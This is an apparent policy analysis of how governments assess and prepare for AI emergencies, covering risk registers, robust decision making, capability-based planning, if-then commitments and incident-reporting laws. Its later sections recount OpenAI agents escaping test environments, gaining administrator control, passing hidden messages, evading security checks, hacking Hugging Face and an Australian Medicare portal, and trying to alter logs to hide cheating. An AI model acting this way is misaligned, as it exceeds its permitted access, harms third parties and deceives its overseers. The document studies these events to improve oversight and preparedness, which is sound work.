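AI affects several of the seven risks, but none is an AI risk in its own right. According to the guide, AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and lower the skill they require. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacks on data, water and police systems each have a likelihood of 5–25 per cent and a moderate impact, which for the data attack means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

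AI remains a chronic risk in the 2026 guide, but departments must now show how chronic risks affect the emergencies they are responsible for. For example, the department responsible for a cyber risk must consider how AI affects it. This is a sensible way to treat a technology that worsens many existing dangers, and it avoids dozens of near-duplicate entries.

The chronic category works less well for a loss of control over AI, which could begin and end within days. Acute risks get a worst-case scenario, scores and an outline of the response needed, while chronic risks get a different kind of assessment, designed for problems that governments deal with over years. The classified assessment may contain more, since the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public edition. But hospitals, banks and local planners use the public edition, which has no loss-of-control scenario for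 them to plan against.

The public register also goes out of date between editions, and the 2025 edition was not replaced for 18 months. The government calls the process dynamic, and officials can revise the classified assessment between editions, but outside planners have to wait for the next public one.

### Why Britain prepared for influenza

Britain's register had rated a pandemic as one of the gravest risks for more than a decade before COVID-19. The assessment still misled planners because its worst-case pandemic was influenza.

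The 2017 register had two relevant entries. In the influenza scenario, up to half the population had symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. In the scenario for new infectious diseases, several thousand people had symptoms and up to 100 died. That was plausible for a disease like SARS, which spread mostly in hospitals and which health officials contained. COVID-19 fit neither entry because it was a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. By the spring of 2023, about 227,000 people in the UK had died with it on their death certificates.

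The influenza scenario got the scale of the disaster about right but led to the wrong preparations. Because pandemic influenza spreads so fast, the government's 2011 strategy assumed nobody could stop it. Officials stockpiled antiviral drugs and planned to treat the sick and cope with large numbers of dead. They gave far less thought to mass testing, large-scale contact tracing, quarantine or the effects of a lockdown. Early warning of COVID-19 also failed, but the country would have had the wrong plan even if the warning had come sooner.

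According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), government planners now consider all five routes by which diseases spread: air, touch, food and water, blood and sex, and insects or other animals.

Planning for common consequences has the same weakness with AI. After a cyberattack, engineers need to restore the same services whoever caused it, but to stop the attack, responders need to know whether they are dealing with a criminal gang, a hostile state or an AI agent that keeps copying itself to new machines. A plan built only on consequences could restore banks' computers while the agent was still running elsewhere.

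### What the reviewers recommended and what changed

Three reviews criticised the British method between 2021 and 2024. The Royal Academy of Engineering examined it at the government's request in 2021. It recommended looking further ahead, using several scenarios for a risk, paying more attention to how one emergency sets off another, and bringing in more outside experts. It also recommended basing priorities more on a risk's impact and the country's preparedness, and less on likelihood.

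A House of Lords committee on risk planning reached similar conclusions that December in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It found the system too centralised and secretive, and poor at handling unlikely but very severe disasters. The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer, and wanted the government to publish the assessment unless doing so would endanger national security.

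The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, was harsher. It concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, with an outdated strategy and a planning system so complicated that responsibilities were unclear. The Inquiry recommended that the government move away from single worst-case scenarios, consider how to prevent disasters as well as cope with them, and put the Cabinet Office, rather than a lead department, in charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of society.

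The government adopted some of this. The 2022 assessment used the longer five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, and the register that followed gave more detail than its predecessors. The government appointed a head of resilience but did not create the new office the Lords had proposed. It split its central emergency staff into one team for long-term planning and another for crises, then merged them again in 2025 as the COBR Directorate. Ministers now give Parliament an annual statement on resilience.

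The UK Government kept the lead department model, despite the Inquiry. It argued in its response that departments know their sectors best and that duplicating their work at the centre would cause confusion. In a national power cut, for instance, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply while the Cabinet Office coordinated the rest of government.

Most risks in the public register also still have only one scenario. A letter after a number marks an extra scenario for the same risk, as with coastal, river and surface-water flooding. By that count, only five risks in the 2026 matrix have more than one. The pandemic, which exposed the problem with relying on a single scenario, still has only one on the matrix, although its written entry may describe variations and the government's guide acknowledges that more or less than half the population could fall ill.

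### The American assessment of global catastrophes

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess dangers that could seriously set back or end human civilisation over the next 30 years. The assessment had to include very unlikely threats, and the Act listed emerging technologies alongside pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change.

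RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024. It covered the natural hazards and four dangers that depend largely on human activity: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably grow further over the next decade. It found the risk from AI especially uncertain, partly because AI could worsen the other dangers as well as cause harm directly. It recommended, among other things, adapting plans to uncertainties that more research will not resolve.

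The Act addresses two gaps in the British method, the short horizon and the neglect of very unlikely disasters, but it does less to ensure that anyone responds to the risks. In Britain, each risk has an owner and officials update the register every year or two, whereas the American assessment is due only once a decade, which is far too rarely for AI.

As follow-up, the Act calls for a strategy to keep civilians supplied with basic needs through a catastrophe, and for a national exercise to test it within a year. It is unclear how far the department has got with either. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days, which would quantify natural and hostile risks to infrastructure and guide federal spending. That would bring the United States closer to the British model. But the US register would share the British one's main gap if it counted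 AI only as a cause of damage to infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

### The case for registers

Supporters can defend registers without claiming that the scores are accurate. The Cabinet Office describes its register as a planning tool, not a prediction. The register's first merit is that it makes someone responsible for each risk. If drinking water fails across a region, ministers know which department should have a plan, and that department knows in advance that ministers will ask for it.

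A common scale also forces departments to justify their claims in front of rivals, because without one each ministry could call its own danger the most urgent. The government revises the register when the evidence changes. In 2026 it raised the impact of a water failure to catastrophic after new analysis showed much larger effects on essential services, and it removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain had reduced its reliance on them. Local planners also use the register, and England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health bodies, write their own for their areas.

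The claim that registers influence spending is harder to prove. With disease X near the top of the register, the government has announced about £1 billion for health protection and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. But after COVID-19, ministers would probably have spent heavily on pandemics wherever the register ranked them. The years before 2020 are a better test. Pandemic influenza was at or near the top of the list, yet officials paused much of their pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

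A high score does not guarantee that anyone will prepare, but an entry in the register creates obligations that do not apply to chronic risks. If loss of control had an entry, a named department would have to write the scenario, submit it to outside experts and set out what a response would require. The department could do most of this without agreeing on how likely the scenario is, and some planning methods do not rank risks by likelihood.

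## Planning for a crisis without predicting it

When experts' estimates of a danger differ a hundredfold, officials can still look for preparations that would be worth having whichever estimate is right. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. Water agencies, flood authorities and defence ministries have developed methods for planning in such cases, and researchers are now trying them on AI.

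### Testing a plan against many futures

Most official analysis follows what Lempert, Popper and colleagues call "predict-then-act" in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013). Analysts agree on a best forecast, then recommend the option that would do best if that forecast came true. This works when the forecast is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise, people argue about the forecast instead of the options, or they adopt a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

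In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, decision-makers first set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to test a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. The decision-makers change the plan to address that weakness, weigh the drawbacks of the change, and have the revised plan tested.

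In 2007, RAND tested a Southern California water agency's existing plan against 200 modelled futures. The plan failed in about 120 of them, meaning it cost at least 20 per cent more than expected. Most of these failures came from three conditions occurring together: less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. If the agency kept the plan's first steps but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted when the gap passed a set size, the failures fell to about 30. The agency also chose some early investment in recycling and storage, which cut them to 25.

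A made-up example shows how the choice can differ from the one a forecaster would make. Suppose a government is considering three ways to prepare for dangerous AI. The table gives the total cost of each in billions of pounds, including both preparation and damage.

| Option | AI progress slows | Attackers gain an advantage | AI agents escape control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 | 40 | 30 |
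| Pay for faster patching | 2 | 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Build general response teams | 3 | 6 | 10 | 3 |

Regret is the cost of an option minus the cost of the best option in the same future. The response teams are the option whose largest regret across the three futures is smallest. If the government can bear a cost of at most £10 billion, they are also the only option that always stays within that limit. But a forecaster who gave the three futures probabilities of 80, 18 and 2 per cent would choose patching, which has an expected cost of £2.7 billion against £3.7 billion for the teams. If the forecaster is right, choosing the teams costs about £1 billion more on average.

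### Dutch flood planning

The Netherlands has used a related method on a national scale. In its Delta Programme, national, regional and local authorities plan for floods and water shortages up to 2100. According to the programme's *The approach*, planners want to be able to change course as they learn more, but they have to start early because the country's last major set of sea defences took decades to build.

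They therefore draw up pathways, which are sequences of measures with points where a later government can switch to another sequence. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) reports that the plan sent to parliament in 2014 used four scenarios of climate and economic change and contained 14 pathways. Some early steps, such as reserving land so that a river can be widened later, only keep options open.

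Planners work backwards from the point at which a measure would stop meeting its goal. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains that they can find the last moment to decide on the next measure by subtracting the time needed to prepare it. Suppose a storm barrier becomes inadequate once the sea has risen 100 centimetres, the sea rises one centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 20 years to prepare. The government must then decide on the replacement by the time the sea has risen 80 centimetres.

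A Signal Group of ten experts watches for such moments. Its indicators include projected sea levels, how often the storm barriers close, and how much sand the beaches need each year. A good indicator gives enough time to act, seldom raises a false alarm and convinces the people in charge, but few indicators do all three. A trend shows up in global sea level earlier than in flood damage, but the damage is more likely to persuade a politician.

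Bloemen works for the Dutch delta commissioner, so he and his co-authors are not neutral, but they report both successes and problems with the pathways. The pathways helped planners win approval for a long-term plan. The method works best for gradual trends such as sea-level rise. It works less well for river floods, which vary so much that a climate trend could take three or four decades to show up in the measurements. Haasnoot and colleagues note that when early signs suggested the sea might rise faster than the scenarios assumed, the programme commissioned more research but did not change the plan. *Governance of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands*, a study based on interviews, found that the pathway maps in use showed only the preferred strategy and did not show which signs should prompt a switch.

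The method has not made flood protection cheap either. In September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, said that spending on water had to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP to at least 2 per cent, and that even this would not prevent all the damage (DutchNews, 2026).

The same backward reasoning is much less forgiving for AI. If a quantity doubles every d months and preparation takes L months, the government has to start when the quantity reaches

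danger level / 2^(L/d).

Suppose officials believe that AI models with a time horizon of 64 hours would be dangerous, and that preparing for them takes two years. If the horizon doubled every four months, they would have to start when it was one hour, which few ministers would find alarming. If it doubled every eight months, they could wait until it reached eight hours. If they did the slow parts of the preparation in advance and cut the rest to four months, they could wait until 32 hours even at the faster rate. The Dutch review their strategy every six years, in which time the horizon would double 18 times at the faster rate, so AI planners would need to review theirs whenever an indicator moved sharply.

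### Lists of what a government must be able to do

Capability-based planning is a way to decide what to prepare. Planners describe a range of scenarios, list the functions responders would have to perform in each, and prioritize those that are useful in many scenarios.

The best-known American example is the Target Capabilities List, which the Department of Homeland Security published in 2007 and derived from 15 national planning scenarios. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards what responders need after an attack. The scenarios also kept influencing the list long after the threats had changed.

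Britain's National Capabilities Assessment checks how well the government could respond to its reasonable worst-case scenarios. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, used a dedicated red team to look for weaknesses. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the "systemic findings", but its public account includes no results for individual capabilities. AI is listed in the national register as a chronic risk and has no worst-case scenario of its own, so the assessment probably tests whether responders could cope with the effects of an AI emergency, not whether they could stop the AI system causing it. The Cabinet Office is also considering using several scenarios for each risk, and changes to its risk-assessment method are due from 2027.

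### A pilot for AI emergencies

Mengesha and colleagues on the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce tried to supply the missing AI scenarios. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks.

Within each class, the researchers made three two-way choices, which gives eight scenarios. For loss of control, the choices are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. The design should produce a total of 32 scenarios, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 28 or 29. When several stories fitted the same combination, the researchers chose the most severe one.

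They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining a function with a target. One example is containing deployed AI, which means cutting running systems off from the people and machines they can reach. Raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, about each capability and score it on two three-point scales.

In one example scenario, copies of an AI model run on servers rented from several cloud companies and disrupt bank payments. To rate how well containment might work, the rater first decides when the government would act. This is the earliest point at which containment is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. The ratings below are invented.

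| Criterion | Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes | The copies are still running |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No | Officials lack the legal powers and contacts |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes | Repairing the banks' systems does not stop the copies |
| Effectiveness | How far would it change the outcome, from 1 to 3? | 3 | It ends the disruption |
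| Externalities | How much harm would the measure itself do, from 1 to 3? | 2 | Other customers lose their servers |

The researchers also rate each scenario's severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential, and they rate this one as national. A government can then apply any of five decision rules.

| Rule | Condition | Containment in this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Passes |
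| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Passes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | Fails |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Passes |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, existential scenario | Fails |

A capability's priority under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. A capability that fails the "deployable" gate keeps its priority, but the government has to build it beforehand. If cutting off the servers also shut down hospitals, the externalities score might rise to 3. Containment would then fail the first three rules and pass only as load-bearing.

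In the pilot, coordinating government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule, so a government could start on both before settling its attitude to risk. The ranking changed under "decisive only", because coordination often helps but seldom ends a crisis by itself. Under that rule, coordinating institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI led with 32 per cent.

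The raters also judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all 12 worked.

These findings rest on very little data. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each. Mengesha and colleagues call the data collection underpowered and consider the ranking tentative. Where no state has ever acted, ratings of "deployable" or "effective" are informed guesses.

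The rules also overlap, which makes the agreement between them less impressive. Any capability that passes "decisive only" or "do no harm" in a scenario also passes "no regret", and all five rules require at least partial effectiveness. The rankings would therefore tend to resemble each other even if the ratings were poor. So far, the procedure is more useful than the rankings, and other teams could repeat it with more raters.

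### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure once a stated threshold is crossed. It specifies when a government will use its capabilities, which a list of those capabilities does not. Several AI developers have adopted such commitments voluntarily, although the idea was first meant for states.

A British version might require the developer to restrict access within a week, and the National Cyber Security Centre to warn hospitals and power companies, if a model completes a simulated attack on a defended network in at least half of AISI's attempts. Parliament would settle the powers, the budget and the responsible officials beforehand, so the government wouldn't lose time arguing about them after the test. The state could also check and enforce companies' own promises.

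Governments would first have to agree on the threshold. Companies' published thresholds already differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues cite climate negotiations as a case where uncertainty about a threshold can block joint action. Officials in crisis exercises have struggled to agree even that a crisis had begun. They can avoid that argument with a written threshold only if they accept it in advance, and the threshold needs revision when the test behind it becomes too easy.

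Someone must then verify that a model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders have no reliable way to check this when a company sets its own limits, and test results vary by chance. Suppose the threshold is a 50 per cent success rate and a model's true rate is 40 per cent. In a test of ten attempts, the model would have a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at least five times and wrongly triggering the measure. With 100 attempts, the chance of a false trigger falls below 3 per cent, but the test takes longer and costs more.

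Keeping the promise under competition may be harder still. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its if-then commitments. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the new version makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures.

A serious argument for that condition is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But a government can't base much of its planning on a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome. A law would bind all domestic developers equally and remove much of this pressure, though a government that feared a foreign rival might be tempted to suspend it for the same reason. Less disruptive measures, such as warning hospitals or calling in an emergency team,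 are more likely to survive such pressure than a pause in development.

### The case for keeping forecasts

Supporters of forecasting can reply that these methods still depend on probabilities but leave them unstated. If planners count every scenario equally, the choice of scenarios determines the result. The American list in effect gave terrorism a weight of 80 per cent, and adding five more cyber scenarios to an AI library would raise the priority of cyber defences without any new evidence. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the make-up of their library acts as a hidden weighting. They also acknowledge that the library fits the British government's "Take-off" scenario for AI in 2030 better than its "Slow Burn" scenario. They defend their approach on the grounds that anyone can see their choices and build a different library.

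Dutch planners use probabilities too. According to Bloemen and colleagues, they usually compare the costs of flood pathways under the most likely rate of change. Dutch law also sets numerical limits on the risk of failure. EenVandaag reports in *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* that the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam is allowed to fail at most once in 100 closures, and that two of the country's six storm barriers did not meet the legal requirements in 2025.

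Planners with limited budgets must also rank their preparations. The Dutch fund for flood protection and fresh water needs about €40 billion up to 2050 and has €28 billion, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*. A minister cannot decide which €12 billion of work to postpone just by knowing that every project would be useful in many futures. The AI pilot's ratings have the same limitation, because they rank capabilities without setting how much to spend on each. Some preparations, such as naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, cost so little that they hardly need ranking.

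For expensive preparations, the two approaches work better together. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured victims. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, so they concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Under most other assumptions it would save them money, and Congress renewed it.

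The same method can narrow the invented choice between patching and response teams. If the chance that attackers gain an advantage stays at 18 per cent, response teams have the lower expected cost when the chance of AI agents escaping control is above about 6.5 per cent. Forecasters can then concentrate on whether the chance is above or below that figure. If their estimates still range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the minister has to decide whether to accept an expected extra cost of up to £1.3 billion for teams that would save £20 billion if the agents escaped.

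## How a government learns that an AI incident has happened

An emergency team cannot respond until someone tells the government that it is needed. Neighbours will call the fire brigade when a factory explodes, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, can break into an organisation's computers without anyone there noticing. The fullest record of what the agent did is usually in its developer's logs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it for almost 12 weeks.

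### From a developer's logs to a minister

The developer has to notice the incident before anyone can report it, and this can take months. OpenAI often runs several tests at once, and they produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. After an alarm, staff still have to work out the cause. Strange network traffic could come from an outside hacker, a faulty program or the company's own model, and the victim may hold the evidence needed to tell which.

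The company then decides whether it must tell anybody. Its lawyers compare the incident with the wording of the law, and its security staff may want to confirm every detail first. If the incident fits no legal definition, the law sets no deadline for reporting it. The company also has to know whom to tell, because a message to the wrong address may sit unread. The office that receives the message then has to recognise its importance and pass it to people who can act, possibly in another ministry or country.

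### The Hugging Face break-in, by date

Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that an agent tried to leave its test environment around 9 July and that the two companies first spoke about the hack on or around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI gave its own dates in the technical report it published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
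|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in an internal software service. An OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a cyber test and decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
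| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alarm sounds, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI says the agents got out a day earlier than Reuters reports, and that the companies were in contact three days earlier, although OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim. In both accounts, OpenAI learned of its role about a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

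The companies connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, a detail the programmer Simon Willison highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If one office had received both Hugging Face's complaint and a report of what OpenAI found on 5 July, it might have linked them sooner.

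Outsiders can check only part of this chronology. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore leaves out the alarms of May and June and the week in which OpenAI worked out the cause, and the public depends mostly on OpenAI's word for those. The dates reflect badly on the company, which is some reason to believe them.

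The most damaging delay came before the attack. OpenAI had two weeks to prevent it after the alarm of 27 June, and staff traced the alarm to the right test. But the people in charge of incident response did not know that the agents were leaving each other messages through the software service, or what that might lead to. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

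It has since promised rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, who can halt a test and who tells the affected parties. Otto (2026) reports in *OpenAI*, an article for the news site CyberScoop, that staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

American states got most of their information after the public did. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more details, and Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena.

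### The Medicare portal, by date

The Medicare case took much longer. On 23 November, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses to reconstruct the sequence of events.

An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the intrusion.

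After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched records of "billions" of past agent runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had logged the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

The usual figure for the whole delay is 84 days, counted from 18 June, the date of the break-in in American time. The delay is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time.

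OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia saw it about 36 hours later in a daily check, began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.

The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute also learned of it that day, but only because a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether anyone had contacted the institute. The agency's head of information security replied that his team had focused on the incident as a cyber problem. The minister's office wanted the institute told soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

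Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact. That was fair for a data breach, since the agent took no personal records and the portal was an old system separate from the main one. But the rating didn't account for how unusual the agent's behaviour was. It had hacked its way round a block on a government website, possibly the first time an AI agent had done so anywhere, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A cyber team that sorts incidents by the data lost has little reason to call a minister about an agent's behaviour.

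The police seem to have been left out altogether. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news article reposted by HeadTopics.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the break-in until the developer noticed | 8 days | Up to 54 days |
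| From then until the developer told the victim | 1 day | At least 29 days |
| From then until the prime minister's office knew | Not applicable | 9 days |
| Total | 9 days | 92 days |

After a delay of three months, the agent that a minister hears about may be well behind the ones its developer is testing.

### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific of the current laws. It gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes a broader duty under the EU's AI Act for the largest general-purpose models, those the Act classes as having systemic risk.

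| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury | Without undue delay |
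| Recipient | The state Office of Emergency Services; other authorities if the danger is imminent | The EU's AI Office |

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it takes effect only in January 2027, so it covered neither case.

A report under SB 53 must include the date and nature of the incident and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The last item matters because both break-ins happened during internal tests. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

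### Whether the laws would have caught the two cases

SB 53 would probably not have required a report on the Medicare portal incident. Most of its reporting triggers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads file names on a statistics server does far less harm than that.

The Hugging Face case is a closer call because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to hide cheating. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. A regulator could argue that this behaviour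 meets the definition. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test and that nobody was in danger.

Even if the law applied, the deadline would depend on what counts as discovery. If discovery came on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. If it came with the alarm of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If it came in late May, when a team saw agents on the internet, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. But an earlier report would have contained less, because in May the company knew that agents had got online without permission but not that they would break into another firm.

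The European duty has a different gap, because it applies only after a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model that it never released did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part, so the company might have had to report that model's share of the attack. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal.

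A report to California would also not necessarily have reached the Australian government. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's 2025 summary, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, the state can share reports with its own legislature and governor, the US federal government and state agencies, but foreign governments are not listed.

Deadlines also have a limited effect when discovery is slow. If OpenAI had been subject to a 15-day reporting deadline for the Medicare incident and had met it, the prime minister's office would have learned of the break-in after 78 days instead of 92, assuming the news still took nine days to move through the Australian government. A 72-hour deadline would have cut this to 66 days. If OpenAI had noticed the break-in within eight days, as it did with Hugging Face, the total would have been 32 days even with the 15-day deadline.

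According to the commentator Goryachev, OpenAI itself urged California in August to strengthen SB 53, citing the Hugging Face incident.

### OpenAI's notices to dozens of organisations

The search that turned up the Medicare incident found many others. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI said on 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity by its models during training and testing. Some of the affected websites belonged to governments, universities and public agencies, partly because OpenAI's models often use such sites for reliable information. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal named the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

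OpenAI chose its own criteria for notifying organisations about incidents. It notifies an organisation if a model may have bypassed security controls or made an online service less available, or if misaligned behaviour harmed a website in some other way. Such harm includes what OpenAI calls "agent spam", such as models using public wiki pages as message boards and leaving others to clean up. OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations when it thinks they need protection, but those organisations can go public themselves.

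These notices went further than the law seems to have required, and many recipients would otherwise never have known. But they are a poor substitute for a report to a government. Each organisation sees only its own incident, so only OpenAI can tell whether 40 small intrusions form a pattern. The company also decides when an incident is ready to disclose. In mid-September it said it would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that needed a minor investigation within 12, according to an email among the Australian documents. That timetable does not limit how long OpenAI can take to put an incident in either group. The Medicare incident had been in the company's files for more than a month.

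### Australia's plans for mandatory reporting

Australia's government has gone furthest since October. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident, though it published neither the review nor its findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation on reporting is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. This is more cautious than the headlines, which announced mandatory reporting.

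Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that a new AI regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Among other duties, it is considering requiring companies to notify it rapidly of incidents, but it has not yet said how many hours or days they would have. HeadTopics reports that national standards due by the end of 2026 should at least specify how companies must notify the government. That could prevent the next warning from being sent to a public tip-off inbox.

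The Australian proposal fits the two cases better than SB 53, because it covers misaligned behaviour even when no one is hurt. In the United States, a federal task force is reviewing reporting, among other subjects.

### Secrets, small offices and firms that stop looking

Companies worry that incident reports will reveal trade secrets or tell criminals about flaws that nobody has fixed. California therefore exempts the reports from public records requests. Companies can also remove trade secrets from the versions that legislators and the governor see, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents. These rules protect the companies well, but an organisation with the same weakness as the last victim may learn nothing about the incident for a year.

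A first report need not contain much secret information. OpenAI's email to Services Australia explained in a few sentences that a model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, listed what the model had read, and offered to provide evidence later. A rival developer would have learned nothing useful from the email, though a hacker might have. That risk is a reason to send such a message privately, but not to wait a month before sending it.

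Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. These records would help researchers more than the emergency services, and companies could publish them after victims had repaired their systems.

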